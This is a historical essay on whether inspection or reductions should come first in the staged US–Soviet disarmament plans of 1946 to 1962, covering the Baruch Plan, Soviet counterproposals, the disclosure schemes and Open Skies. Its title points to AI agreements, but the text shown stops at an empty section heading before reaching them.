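# Inspection first or reductions first: the staged disarmament plans of 1946 to 1962 and what they suggest for agreements on AI

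## What was being negotiated, and why the order mattered

Between 1946 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed many rival disarmament plans and debated them mostly in committees linked to the United Nations. The talks began with the atomic bomb and grew during the 1950s to cover armies, navies, air forces and military budgets. By the end, both governments said they wanted *general and complete disarmament*, under which every state would give up all forces and weapons beyond those it needed for internal order. No treaty on that scale followed. Nearly all the plans were divided into stages, each with its own list of cuts, and the two governments disagreed throughout about how much inspection should come before, with or after each cut.

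The two governments defined the goal in a joint statement of principles on 20 September 1961, which the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) reprints. States would keep only the non-nuclear arms, forces and facilities that they agreed were necessary to maintain order and protect their citizens, and they would supply men for a United Nations peace force. Armed forces, bases, stocks of nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons, military schools and military spending would be eliminated. The Soviet draft treaty of 1962 would have left each state a police or militia force with light firearms and abolished conscription, war ministries and general staffs.

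The phrase came to dominate the talks after the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed complete disarmament within four years to the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had outlined a more cautious three-stage plan there the day before. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) argue in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* that Khrushchev's speech was such effective propaganda that both sides afterwards felt compelled to keep detailed packages on the table while they discussed more manageable subjects. They also judge that the Soviet government offered its comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962 mainly for propaganda. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for their study, and they tend to call a Soviet plan feasible when it is close to the Western position, so their verdict needs some discounting. Even a plan meant for show,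 however, had to specify who would inspect what, and when.

### The problem of order

Suppose two hostile states agree to scrap their weapons in stages, and each knows its own arsenal well and the other's badly. If the cuts come before inspection, an honest state destroys its weapons while the other may only pretend to. The honest state discovers this late, if at all, and by then it is weaker. If inspection comes before the cuts, the inspectors learn where the bases, depots and factories are. If the other side then finds a reason not to disarm, the inspected state has revealed its secrets and got no cuts in return. It cannot take back what the inspectors learned, and moving a base is slow and expensive.

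Two positions follow from these fears. The *verification-first* position holds that disclosure and inspection must be in place before reductions and bans, or stay ahead of them. The *limits-first* position holds that a ban or a large cut must come first, and that inspectors may check only the measures the parties have agreed to and carried out.

Cheating also matters more as the cuts go deeper. If two states each declare 1,000 missiles and one hides another 200, the cheat starts with 1,200 missiles against 1,000, an advantage of a fifth. Once each state has destroyed half of its declared stock, the figures are 700 and 500. After nine-tenths they are 300 and 100, and when all the declared missiles are gone, the cheat has 200 and its rival has none. Inspectors could watch the destruction of every declared missile, and truthfully report that both states had made every cut on time, without finding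 the hidden 200.

Inspectors who checked only the destruction of weapons would have missed any excess among the *retained arms*, the weapons and forces that a state may lawfully keep after a given cut. To confirm that a state has only 500 missiles left after destroying 500, someone must count the remaining missiles and also search places where the state claims to have none. Such a search is much more intrusive than a visit to a site where weapons are destroyed, and much closer to spying.

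The parties also had to settle which weapons would go first. The plans focused on *delivery vehicles*, the missiles, aircraft, ships and guns that can carry a nuclear weapon to its target. These are generally bigger than the bombs they carry and harder to hide. By May 1955 the Soviet government had conceded that states could secretly make atomic and hydrogen bombs despite any international controls. Starting with delivery vehicles therefore offered a way to disarm without finding every bomb, although it would also immediately weaken the side that relied on them most.

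The dispute about order thus covered more than when inspectors would arrive. According to Clemens and Griffiths, in the spring of 1955 the Western delegations wanted inspectors in place before each stage began, while the Soviet delegation wanted them to take up their posts as it began. The Western text gave inspectors access to any installation they needed for their work, but the Soviet text limited them to the objects under their supervision. The Western delegations would have moved to the next stage only after a report from the inspectors, whereas the Soviet delegation proposed a fixed timetable of six to twelve months a stage.

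Inspection on equal terms would have revealed more about Soviet forces than about American ones. Much about American forces was already public because Congress debated military spending openly, newspapers reported on bases, and foreigners could travel widely. The Soviet government published little of this kind and restricted travel. Its secrecy was a military asset, since an attacker who does not know where the bases are cannot aim at them. Soviet conduct in the talks is consistent with a wish to protect that secrecy, though it does not prove one. In November 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, offered aerial photography for 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances, a zone that took in much of NATO's defences and little Soviet territory. In 1960 the Soviet delegation would not let anyone verify the force totals from which it promised to cut, and Khrushchev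 complained to the British prime minister that the West wanted controls only to gather espionage data for NATO. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* records that in 1961 Valerian Zorin, the chief Soviet negotiator, told his American counterpart, John McCloy, that control which went beyond disarmament measures became the collection of intelligence. But the same secrecy gave the Americans good reason to insist on inspection. Outsiders were more likely to notice a hidden missile force in the United States than in the Soviet Union, so an unchecked Soviet promise was worth less to Washington than an unchecked American one was to Moscow.

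### The forums and the plans

The table lists the bodies that debated the plans and the main proposals put to each. The dates come from Clemens and Griffiths, the UN paper of 1977 and the Committee on Disarmament's *Tabulation of Proposals Concerning Nuclear Disarmament* (1982).

| Forum | Dates | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Created 24 January 1946, dissolved 11 January 1952 | American plan for an international atomic authority (14 June 1946); Soviet draft convention banning atomic weapons (19 June 1946) |
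| UN Disarmament Commission and its Subcommittee | Commission created 11 January 1952; Subcommittee met at intervals from 13 May 1954 to 6 September 1957 | American plan for progressive disclosure (14 March 1952); Anglo-French memorandum on phases (11 June 1954); Soviet two-stage plan (10 May 1955); American "Open Skies" plan for aerial inspection (July 1955); Soviet plan for conventional forces (27 March 1956); Western package of partial measures (29 August 1957) |
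| Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament | 15 March to 29 April and 7 to 27 June 1960 | Soviet programme of September 1959; Western three-stage plan (16 March); revised Soviet plan (7 June); American programme (27 June) |
| Bilateral American-Soviet talks | 19 June to 19 September 1961, in Washington, Moscow and New York | Joint statement of agreed principles (20 September) |
| Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament | From 14 March 1962 | Soviet draft treaty (15 March); American outline of a treaty (18 April); amendments to both later in the year |

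The Atomic Energy Commission dealt only with atomic energy. In 1952 the General Assembly dissolved it and, in the same resolution, created the Disarmament Commission to consider all armed forces and armaments. The detailed bargaining moved in 1954 to the Subcommittee, where the Soviet Union alone faced the United States, Britain, France and Canada. They met in private, on the understanding that the verbatim record would eventually become public. In August 1957 Zorin attacked the Western powers there for ninety minutes, and the Soviet Union then refused to take any further part.

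The next forum, the Ten-Nation Committee, gave the Soviet bloc parity, with five members from each side. It met in Geneva, where relations were poor from the start and worsened in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed. On 27 June the Polish chairman refused to let the Western delegates speak and declared the conference over, and the Communist delegations walked out. American and Soviet negotiators resumed talks in private a year later. They agreed on their joint statement of principles during a crisis over Berlin, within three weeks of the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. Clemens and Griffiths date a firm American commitment to general and complete disarmament from that statement.

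The Eighteen-Nation Committee added eight states outside the two blocs: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France refused to attend, so seventeen took part. The old Disarmament Commission still formally existed but, according to *United Nations Disarmament Commission*, an outline by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), met only occasionally after 1959.

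Alongside these comprehensive plans the governments held separate talks on narrower subjects, chiefly a ban on nuclear tests and precautions against surprise attack.

### Where the usual summary goes wrong

Histories often reduce the dispute to the Americans wanting inspection first and the Soviets wanting disarmament first. Sliwon (2015), in *Lessons Learned from 70 years of nuclear weapons*, writes that in 1946 the Soviet Union preferred disarmament before any control on nuclear technology. This is a fair description of that year, since the Soviet draft convention would have had states destroy all atomic weapons within three months and work out most of the controls afterwards.

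Describing the dispute as inspection first against reductions first becomes less accurate in the later rounds. In September 1954 the Soviet government dropped its old demand for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons regardless of controls. It wavered the next February, but by March 1955 it accepted inspectors from the start of each stage. Its plan of March 1956, which covered only conventional forces, went further and would have set up the control body a month before the first reductions, with access to military units, bases, stores and arms factories. Clemens and Griffiths remark that most commentators of the time overlooked this. But in April 1957 the Soviet side offered weaker controls for a first stage than it had already accepted in principle, and in 1960 each side was again accusing the other of getting the sequence backwards. The Communist delegations said that the West wanted control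 now and disarmament later, while the Western delegations said that the Soviet programme let inspectors in only once disarmament was over.

In the joint principles of 1961 the two governments agreed that strict international control should apply to all disarmament measures "from beginning to end", so both drafts of 1962 had inspection begin with the first cut. Under the Soviet draft, inspectors would have checked whatever a state was reducing, destroying or converting to peaceful use, and also that arms production had stopped. Under the American outline, they would also have verified the remaining weapons and forces. Soviet negotiators accepted "control over disarmament" but refused "control over armaments", meaning inspection of weapons not yet due for elimination. In the example of the hidden missiles, inspectors would have watched the first 500 being eliminated under both drafts, but only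 the American one would have let them check the 500 that were supposed to remain.

The old summary is still partly true for retained arms. The Soviet draft gave inspectors access at any time to any point in a country's territory, but only after general and complete disarmament was finished. The Soviet position was therefore still limits-first, whereas the Americans wanted these inspections to start when there were still weapons to hide.

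## The Baruch Plan: when would the United States give up its bombs?

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so the dispute over whether inspection or reductions should come first was about when Washington would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. American officials addressed this question twice that year, in a consultants' report in March and in a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June, but gave no date either time.

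### An authority to own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what safeguards the country would need. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and three company executives. The consultants set out their scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

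The consultants decided that inspection could not work alone. Under inspection alone, states would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and let inspectors in. But power stations and bombs use the same uranium and much of the same machinery, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the product. The consultants preferred to take the dangerous plants away from states. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and an inspector only has to find it.

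They called this body the Atomic Development Authority and placed it under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, build and run the plants that make bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do other research and, under licence, run smaller reactors on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or altered to make it unfit for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but this would warn other governments, which could then turn the plants on their own territory to military use.

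### What would come first

The Authority would first have to gain control of raw materials, which meant sending geologists and mining engineers to survey many countries. The consultants thought that existing knowledge of the ores might let the Authority limit this access from the start and narrow it as the survey ruled areas out, though it would keep the right to return to any region. This was a demanding first step for a closed country, since foreign experts would be travelling there before anything happened to the American bombs.

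American knowledge would pass to the international side in four instalments, which Acheson's committee outlined in its covering letter.

| Point in the process | What the United States would disclose | What the Authority would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments debate the plan | Theoretical facts needed to judge whether the plan could work | Nothing, since it would not yet exist |
| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science, but not industrial know-how or bomb design | Surveying and taking over raw materials, starting research |
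| The Authority is ready for industrial production | The technology of the plants | Running reactors and separation plants |
| Last stage | How to build a bomb | Research on explosives |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first instalment might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The committee seriously doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could work that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, little more than three years after that estimate.

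Control over physical things would pass in the same order, from raw materials to industrial production and then to explosives. The committee wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but its government would choose when, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation".

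The consultants sketched two ways a treaty could set the timing. The Authority's charter could bar certain steps until a set number of years had passed, or it could require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on other functions. The consultants left the choice to the negotiators because they thought the order of the steps might decide whether states accepted the scheme but would not affect whether it worked.

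That separation is too neat, because a scheme that takes years to build can break down halfway, and the order of the steps determines who is better off when it does. The consultants wrote that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because its plants would still be on American soil. They offered other countries no such assurance.

### Baruch's conditions

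President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch wanted to draft his own proposal but adopted most of the consultants' plan, with one major change. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, but Baruch insisted on penalties that no veto could block.

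Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, quoted its central passage for his government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Governments would first agree on an adequate system of control, which would include renouncing the bomb as a weapon. They would then put the system into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Only then would the manufacture of bombs stop, the parties dispose of existing bombs as the treaty prescribed, and the Authority receive full information on the know-how.

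Baruch thus set a condition for giving up the bombs but no date. He did not say how long governments could take to agree, what would count as effective operation, or how soon after that the last bomb had to be given up. He also left open whether "disposed of" meant destroyed or handed to the Authority as nuclear material.

In December Baruch proposed a new text, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The treaty would set out a sequence of stages, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission would decide when each was complete. This was an early form of the *transition decision*, the formal finding that one stage is over and the next may begin. The treaty would also ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and provide for the disposal of existing ones, again without a date. Most of the Commission's twelve members sided with Washington, so in theory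 they could have kept finding control inadequate, and the United States would have kept its bombs.

The plan was risky for Moscow because it might fail partway through. If it had failed in its third year, the Soviet Union would already have admitted the geologists and given up its uranium mines, and it could not lawfully have built a bomb in the meantime. The United States would have revealed much of its science, but it might still have had its stockpile and its plants.

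### Gromyko's convention

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that put disarmament first, the reverse of Baruch's order. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), a collection published in English in Moscow, reprints the text. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, ban their production and storage, and destroy all finished and unfinished stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would treat any violation as a grave crime against humanity and pass laws within six months to punish offenders. No article provided for inspectors. The treaty would take effect once the Security Council approved it and half the signatories ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council, so the United States could have stopped it by declining to ratify.

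The three-month clause would have applied only to the United States, since no other country had bombs to destroy. But Gromyko's draft did not mention mines, reactors or separation plants. The Americans could have kept theirs and used them to make bombs again in a crisis. The Soviet Union could have gone on building its own, and nobody would have had the right to inspect them.

Gromyko defended this order at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that a full system of control would take a long time to work out even if the talks went smoothly, so governments should ban the weapons now while they worked on the rest. He noted that they had already outlawed poison gas and bacteriological warfare. The comparison is weak because the agreements he cited prohibited the use of those weapons in war, and any use would be obvious. His own draft also banned making and storing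 atomic bombs, which a government could do in secret.

He had a stronger case when he complained that Washington was still making bombs while it negotiated, and that some people wanted it to continue until every state had accepted the American plan. He called this a lever of political pressure. The Acheson committee's letter had left the American government free to keep making bombs.

At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) he put the limits-first position most simply, arguing that governments must decide what control is for before they control anything. To the objection that a state might break the ban, he replied that a state might break any treaty. That is true, but a state would have gained more by breaking a ban on atomic bombs than by breaking most other treaties.

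### The veto on punishment

Baruch's clause on punishment drew much of the public attention, but it was a separate issue from the order of the stages. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose sanctions only if all five permanent members agreed, so each could block sanctions against itself or a friendly state. Baruch wanted them to give up that veto when a state broke the atomic treaty. Gromyko answered that this would violate the Charter and treat the great powers from the outset as the likely offenders. He did accept that the control body could make everyday decisions on inspection by majority vote.

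Settling the dispute over the veto would not have settled when the United States gave up its bombs. The American plan let it keep them until control was working, while the Soviet draft required their destruction before anyone had agreed on inspectors. Kihss (1946), in the newspaper report *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the veto the only major point of difference, but also recorded that Gromyko asked again that day for an early ban, while the majority insisted that any ban belonged in the control treaty.

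The clause probably mattered less than the argument over it suggests. That December, TIME remarked that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment as well. The Commission's report also noted that a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence, which the Charter allows them to exercise without a Council vote.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. According to TIME, only Australia and Brazil supported his demand for an immediate vote, and Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had made it known that they disliked American inflexibility. He made his first concession by accepting a Canadian amendment, which sent the draft back to a working committee to bring its wording closer to a General Assembly resolution on disarmament. On 30 December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union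 and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy's history gives the date as 31 December, which was the deadline for sending the report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet offers of 1947 and 1948

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed an International Control Commission, which its convention had lacked. The Commission would have its own staff and periodically inspect mines, plants and stores of atomic material. Inspectors could examine records, weigh and analyse materials, demand explanations, and carry out special inspections if they suspected a breach of the ban. Governments would keep ownership of their plants and remain free to do peaceful research. The Commission could only recommend action to governments or the Security Council.

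Baruch's scheme began control with raw materials. The proposal would have begun it at all atomic enterprises at once, so inspectors would have entered the American plants at the same time as the Soviet mines. But the control convention would have followed from the convention banning the weapons, and Gromyko continued to demand that the ban come first.

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet government gave up that demand. On 25 September it asked the General Assembly to recommend that the five permanent members cut all their forces by a third within a year, that atomic weapons be banned, and that a control body be set up within the framework of the Security Council. The Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, described a further Soviet draft at the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948). States would sign one convention banning atomic weapons and another controlling atomic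 energy, and both would take effect at the same time.

This narrowed the gap, but less than it seemed to. Even if both treaties entered into force on the same day, inspectors would need months or years to recruit staff, find the plants and learn how they worked. The American consultants had expected their own scheme to take years to reach reasonably full operation. Unless the treaties tied the destruction of bombs to the progress of inspection, the ban would still have taken effect before the controls were working. Ristić himself said in the same speech that the first step must be to destroy the existing weapons and stop making new ones.

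The majority also objected to the control that was on offer. The American delegate, Hickerson, gave the reasons at the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949):

- As long as states held explosive material and the plants to make it, no inspection could be stronger than their good faith. An international agency therefore had to run the plants.
- Periodic visits to declared plants were not enough. Inspectors had to be present continuously, and they needed the right to search for plants that a state had not declared.
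- A defective treaty would be worse than none, because an aggressor could gain a head start while everyone else felt safe.

As an example, Hickerson cited the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky's statement that his country was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains, and pointed out that the same explosives could destroy cities. The Czechoslovak delegate, Clementis, replied that nobody could call Soviet-style control inadequate until the Commission had drafted a convention, and that some control was better than none. They disagreed about whether weak inspection reduces danger or merely hides it, and a simultaneous signature could not have settled that question.

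The UN General Assembly approved the majority's plan in November 1948. Earlier that year, the United States had proposed that the UN Atomic Energy Commission suspend its work. The Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, attacked the proposal in the Security Council as a way of wrecking the Assembly's resolutions.

Hickerson was only a little clearer than Baruch about when the United States would give up its bombs. He said the Commission would declare each stage finished, and nuclear fuel would come out of American and Soviet weapons at the same moment. That promise made sense only because the Soviet Union now had a bomb too. Vyshinsky had quoted the passage about continued manufacture in the Acheson committee's letter. Hickerson said it meant only that a nation need not destroy its bombs until it was satisfied that nobody could make more. This rule was firmer than the committee's, which had left the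 date to the American government's judgement. Clementis complained that the majority had still avoided any commitment on the time or manner of the ban.

### What the two governments wanted

The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an online collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. Its editors add that they did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable. On 27 October 1946 Molotov cabled Stalin about a speech that would propose general arms reductions and a ban on the military use of atomic energy. On 7 November, in a cable that discussed the American reaction, he suggested adding an international control body set up through the Security Council. Control thus seems to have been a later addition to the Soviet programme. A draft directive of November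 1948 told the Soviet delegation to respond to a plan for quotas on atomic production by saying that quotas were useless without a ban.

In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. This is Lindsay's account of a private conversation, but it agrees with Soviet public statements. Gromyko called the Baruch Plan a scheme for an international trust under American direction, and Potyarkin and Kortunov complain that it would have let the United States gather military intelligence in other countries. Together, these sources suggest that Moscow wanted the American bombs gone and its own atomic industry free of foreign owners and, as far as possible, foreign inspectors. A convention like the one the Soviet Union proposed in 1946 would have achieved both.

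Soviet-bloc delegates said Washington had never wanted a settlement. Ristić argued that the United States meant to keep its bombs for intimidation while other countries surrendered their mines and factories. The American record partly supports this reading. Baruch attached a demand about the veto that the Soviet Union was very likely to refuse, and the Department of Energy's historians write that American officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal. The United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations.

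The strongest evidence that the United States was sincere is in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report accepted that the scheme would probably end the American monopoly sooner, and warned that the Authority might never come into being if the United States released information too cautiously. Acheson's committee, which included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, recommended the scheme as the best framework available. Even if Washington wanted the talks to succeed, it had a reason to keep its bombs. It was demobilising its army quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

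The two readings fit different people and different months. The consultants appear to have meant their offer, while Baruch defended it so rigidly that he irritated his allies. But even a sincere offer asked the Soviet Union to open its territory first and trust the United States to disarm at an unknown date. The consultants had suggested that a treaty could reduce this uncertainty by setting a number of years or requiring a certificate that raw materials were under control, but Baruch's terms of June and December included neither. After his talk with Sobolev, Lindsay concluded that even a halt in bomb production would not bring the Russians to accept inspection. He may have been right, but Washington did not test this by offering a halt.

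## Plans to count weapons before cutting them, 1951 to 1957

In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed a disarmament programme that went beyond the atomic bomb to cover weapons of every kind. States would declare what they had and let inspectors check the declarations before any cuts began. By 1957 the American government had given up this approach and was offering a modest first cut under partial inspection.

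### Disclosure in stages

American and British officials drafted the scheme together in the autumn of 1951. Hickerson sent the draft to the secretary of state for approval in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*. The drafters described continuing disclosure and verification as "a first and indispensable step" in any honest programme. States would reveal all their forces and armaments, including atomic weapons, and keep reporting on them, while inspectors checked that the figures were complete and accurate. States would enter each stage "when, and only when" they had satisfactorily completed the one before, but the drafters did not specify who would judge whether they had.

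The three governments put the scheme into a draft resolution, which Podtserov (1951), in *Telegram, Podtserov to Cde. A.A. Gromyko*, sent to Moscow on 19 November. Copies went to Stalin and seven of his senior colleagues. In January 1952 the General Assembly told its new Disarmament Commission to begin with plans for disclosure, and on 5 April the American delegation submitted its own. Its planners had arranged the stages so that states would release the facts Washington considered least sensitive first:

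- In the early stages each state would give the numbers of its armed forces, including police, paramilitary units and organised reserves, and the types and amounts of their weapons.
- In the fourth stage it would explain how its atomic weapons plants were designed and run, and how much they had produced.
- In the fifth stage it would disclose where its atomic weapons were, how many it had and of what types.

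An interdepartmental group had put the weapons plants and the weapons in one stage. The American Atomic Energy Commission (1952), the federal agency that made the country's bombs, asked for separate stages. It also wanted governments to agree completely on international control of atomic energy before anyone entered the third stage. That would have delayed the sensitive half of the plan until the two sides settled a dispute that had already lasted six years. The State Department recorded that the French delegation wanted three stages instead of five.

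A more basic problem, according to the Commission, was that the United States and the Soviet Union had already made so much bomb material that technical methods alone could not fully assure anyone that a country had declared all of it. American officials therefore knew early in 1952 that inspectors might never be able to confirm the most important declaration in the plan.

The order of disclosure favoured the United States. Because American forces were already so open to view, the United States would have given up little in the early stages, while the Soviet government would have given up much of its secrecy long before it learned anything about the American stockpile.

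The drafters of 1951 suggested capping each country's forces at 1 per cent of its population, with a maximum of a million men, and its military production at perhaps 5 per cent of national output. In May 1952 the three governments proposed force levels for the five great powers, but they did not explain how disclosure would lead to cuts. In November 1952 Meyers's *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission* listed the relationship between the main parts of the programme as a subject on which the Americans might still write a paper.

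Meyers also admitted that the talks were producing little except propaganda benefits, though he thought these were large enough to justify continuing. Hickerson had wanted the draft approved quickly so that the United States could get the most out of it in the General Assembly. Neither comment proves that Washington would have refused a deal, and Meyers did want to show Moscow that an accommodation was still possible. But officials who expected a Soviet refusal had little reason to work out when the cuts would start.

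### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government rejected the Western proposal on 16 November 1951 and called again for a convention banning atomic weapons. In January 1952 it repeated that the ban and the controls should take effect together, and that inspectors must not interfere in a state's domestic affairs. It offered to disclose official data on its forces, according to Meyers, and still wanted the great powers to cut their forces by a third.

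Delegates from the Soviet bloc objected to the plan at a meeting on 12 November 1953, recorded in the United Nations' *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* (1953). Baranovsky, speaking for Ukraine, said the United States and NATO wanted to gather data on other countries' forces and postpone reductions indefinitely. He pointed out that the plan even allowed aerial surveys, and that information on weapons of mass destruction would come last. Kiselyov, speaking for Byelorussia, complained that the Americans would learn about everyone else's armaments without revealing their own atomic stockpile.

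They were right that no stage of disclosure obliged anyone to scrap a weapon. Kiselyov was wrong about the stockpile, since the United States would have had to declare it in the fifth stage. But the process might never have got that far. If it had stopped after the third stage, the Americans would have had the Soviet troop figures and kept their atomic secrets.

Baranovsky also argued that governments had to ban weapons of mass destruction before inspections began, because otherwise they could keep making the weapons even after inspectors arrived. He compared control before a ban to a farmer buying cows before he had a farm. He accepted that some time might pass between the ban and the start of inspections, but thought the promise not to use the weapons would have some value in the meantime. This was essentially Gromyko's argument of 1947, and it did not answer the objection that a state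 could use the interval to hide its bombs.

### Cuts that wait for inspectors

On 11 June 1954 Britain and France proposed a compromise between counting first and cutting first. States would disarm in phases, each starting once inspectors were ready to supervise it, so they could begin cutting before they had counted everything. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 25 May the Americans had submitted a paper on the rights, powers and functions that international control bodies would need.

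The Soviet government agreed in September 1954 to negotiate on the basis of the Anglo-French memorandum. By March 1955 the Western delegations had developed it into the following sequence, which Clemens and Griffiths set beside the Soviet version:

1. States freeze their armed forces and military spending.
2. They make the first of two rounds of cuts in troops and conventional weapons, and stop producing nuclear weapons at the end of it.
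3. They make the second round of cuts, and then eliminate their nuclear weapons.
4. They may later reduce their forces to what they need for internal security and their duties to the United Nations.

The Soviet delegation wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons at the start of the second round. The order of the cuts mattered because Western governments relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the large Soviet army. Eliminating the weapons first would leave Western Europe facing that army without them, while shrinking the army first would take away Moscow's main advantage and leave the American bombs in place. On 19 April Britain and France suggested a point halfway between the two positions, banning the weapons once states had made three-quarters of the conventional cuts. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they heard Moscow's response.

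### The Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

The Soviet government conceded more in its reply than the Western delegations had expected. It had previously wanted every great power to cut its forces by a third, which would have preserved the largest army's lead. It now accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted a single control body instead of two, 1954 instead of 1955 as the base period for the freeze, and the Western position on when nuclear disarmament should take place.

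In the same document, the Soviet Union conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making bombs in secret, so a treaty that claimed to control nuclear weapons would create a false sense of security. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told a conference of Soviet allies the next day: "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The proposal still called for complete nuclear disarmament. Clemens and Griffiths regard this as a contradiction, and it was one, because a country that cheated would have ended with a monopoly, as with the hidden missiles.

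The Soviet government offered two partial answers. Governments would first settle the main disputes of the Cold War, which would build enough trust for broader disarmament. During the first stage they would also set up ground control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The posts would watch for preparations for a surprise attack, since an army on the move is much easier to see than a stock of bombs. States would not have had to open their weapons factories for this. The Soviet government also proposed ending nuclear tests in the first stage, under an international commission. This was the first time a great power had offered a test ban.

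The plan had other weaknesses. It allowed only a year for each stage, and the United States would have had to close its overseas bases in 1956 and 1957. Violations would go to the Security Council, where permanent members had a veto. The plan also did not settle the old disagreements over when inspectors would arrive, what they could see, and how one stage would lead to the next.

Even so, the first Western reactions were warm. Jules Moch of France called the move historic and "too good to be true", and James Wadsworth of the United States said he was gratified that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. But on 18 May, over Soviet protests, the Western majority adjourned the Subcommittee until after the heads of government met in July. In June President Eisenhower approved his officials' conclusion that halting hydrogen bomb tests was not in the American interest except as part of a comprehensive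 agreement with safeguards.

At the July meeting in Geneva, Bulganin presented a revised version that dropped the passage on secret weapons, the two-year timetable and the closure of foreign bases. He added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the forces of smaller states, which would have stopped West Germany from building its planned army of 500,000. The Western leaders did not return to the positions their delegates had defended in the spring. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every American disarmament position from before the Geneva meeting, so the United States no longer stood by the force levels and nuclear timetable that Moscow had just accepted.

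The American delegation said it needed more research on the problem of control, which the Soviet government had also raised. The problem was real, and an unverifiable nuclear ban would have been dangerous. But the American Atomic Energy Commission had identified the problem in 1952, and the delegation kept proposing complete nuclear disarmament for three more years. It withdrew the proposal only after the Soviet side had accepted much of it. This lends some support to the suspicion that Washington had been comfortable with the offer partly because Moscow kept refusing it.

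The Soviet move also does not prove that Moscow was ready to admit inspectors. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, warn that Soviet leaders may have taken a conciliatory position only to ease tension with the West, with no intention of accepting serious inspection. Western governments could have tested this by continuing to negotiate over inspectors' access.

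### Open Skies: inspection without a limit

At Geneva, Eisenhower instead proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Stassen had reported to him in May that guarding against surprise attack was extremely important and that any inspection system should include aircraft.

Open Skies would not have required either country to give up a soldier or a bomb. Its advocates hoped that warning of an attack would calm both sides and lead to disarmament later. The plan therefore put inspection ahead of reductions even more than the disclosure scheme of 1952, which was at least accompanied by a proposal for later force ceilings. Moscow would have lost secrecy immediately and gained little in return. In December the General Assembly passed a resolution that gave priority to Open Skies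 and the control posts proposed by the Soviet Union, but did not mention the proposal of 10 May. The Soviet bloc voted against the resolution.

Western military planners later had doubts of their own about aerial inspection. In July 1957, *Sixth Telegram from the Secretary General* (Spaak, 1957) reported that NATO's Standing Group, a committee of senior officers, thought air inspection alone would favour the Soviet Union, because Soviet spies in the West could check on the ground what the photographs showed. The Standing Group wanted ground inspectors as well. It also wanted Western crews to fly over Soviet territory without Soviet colleagues, who might otherwise see their best cameras and electronic equipment. The West German government opposed mobile ground teams in the first phase.

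### A modest cut with partial inspection

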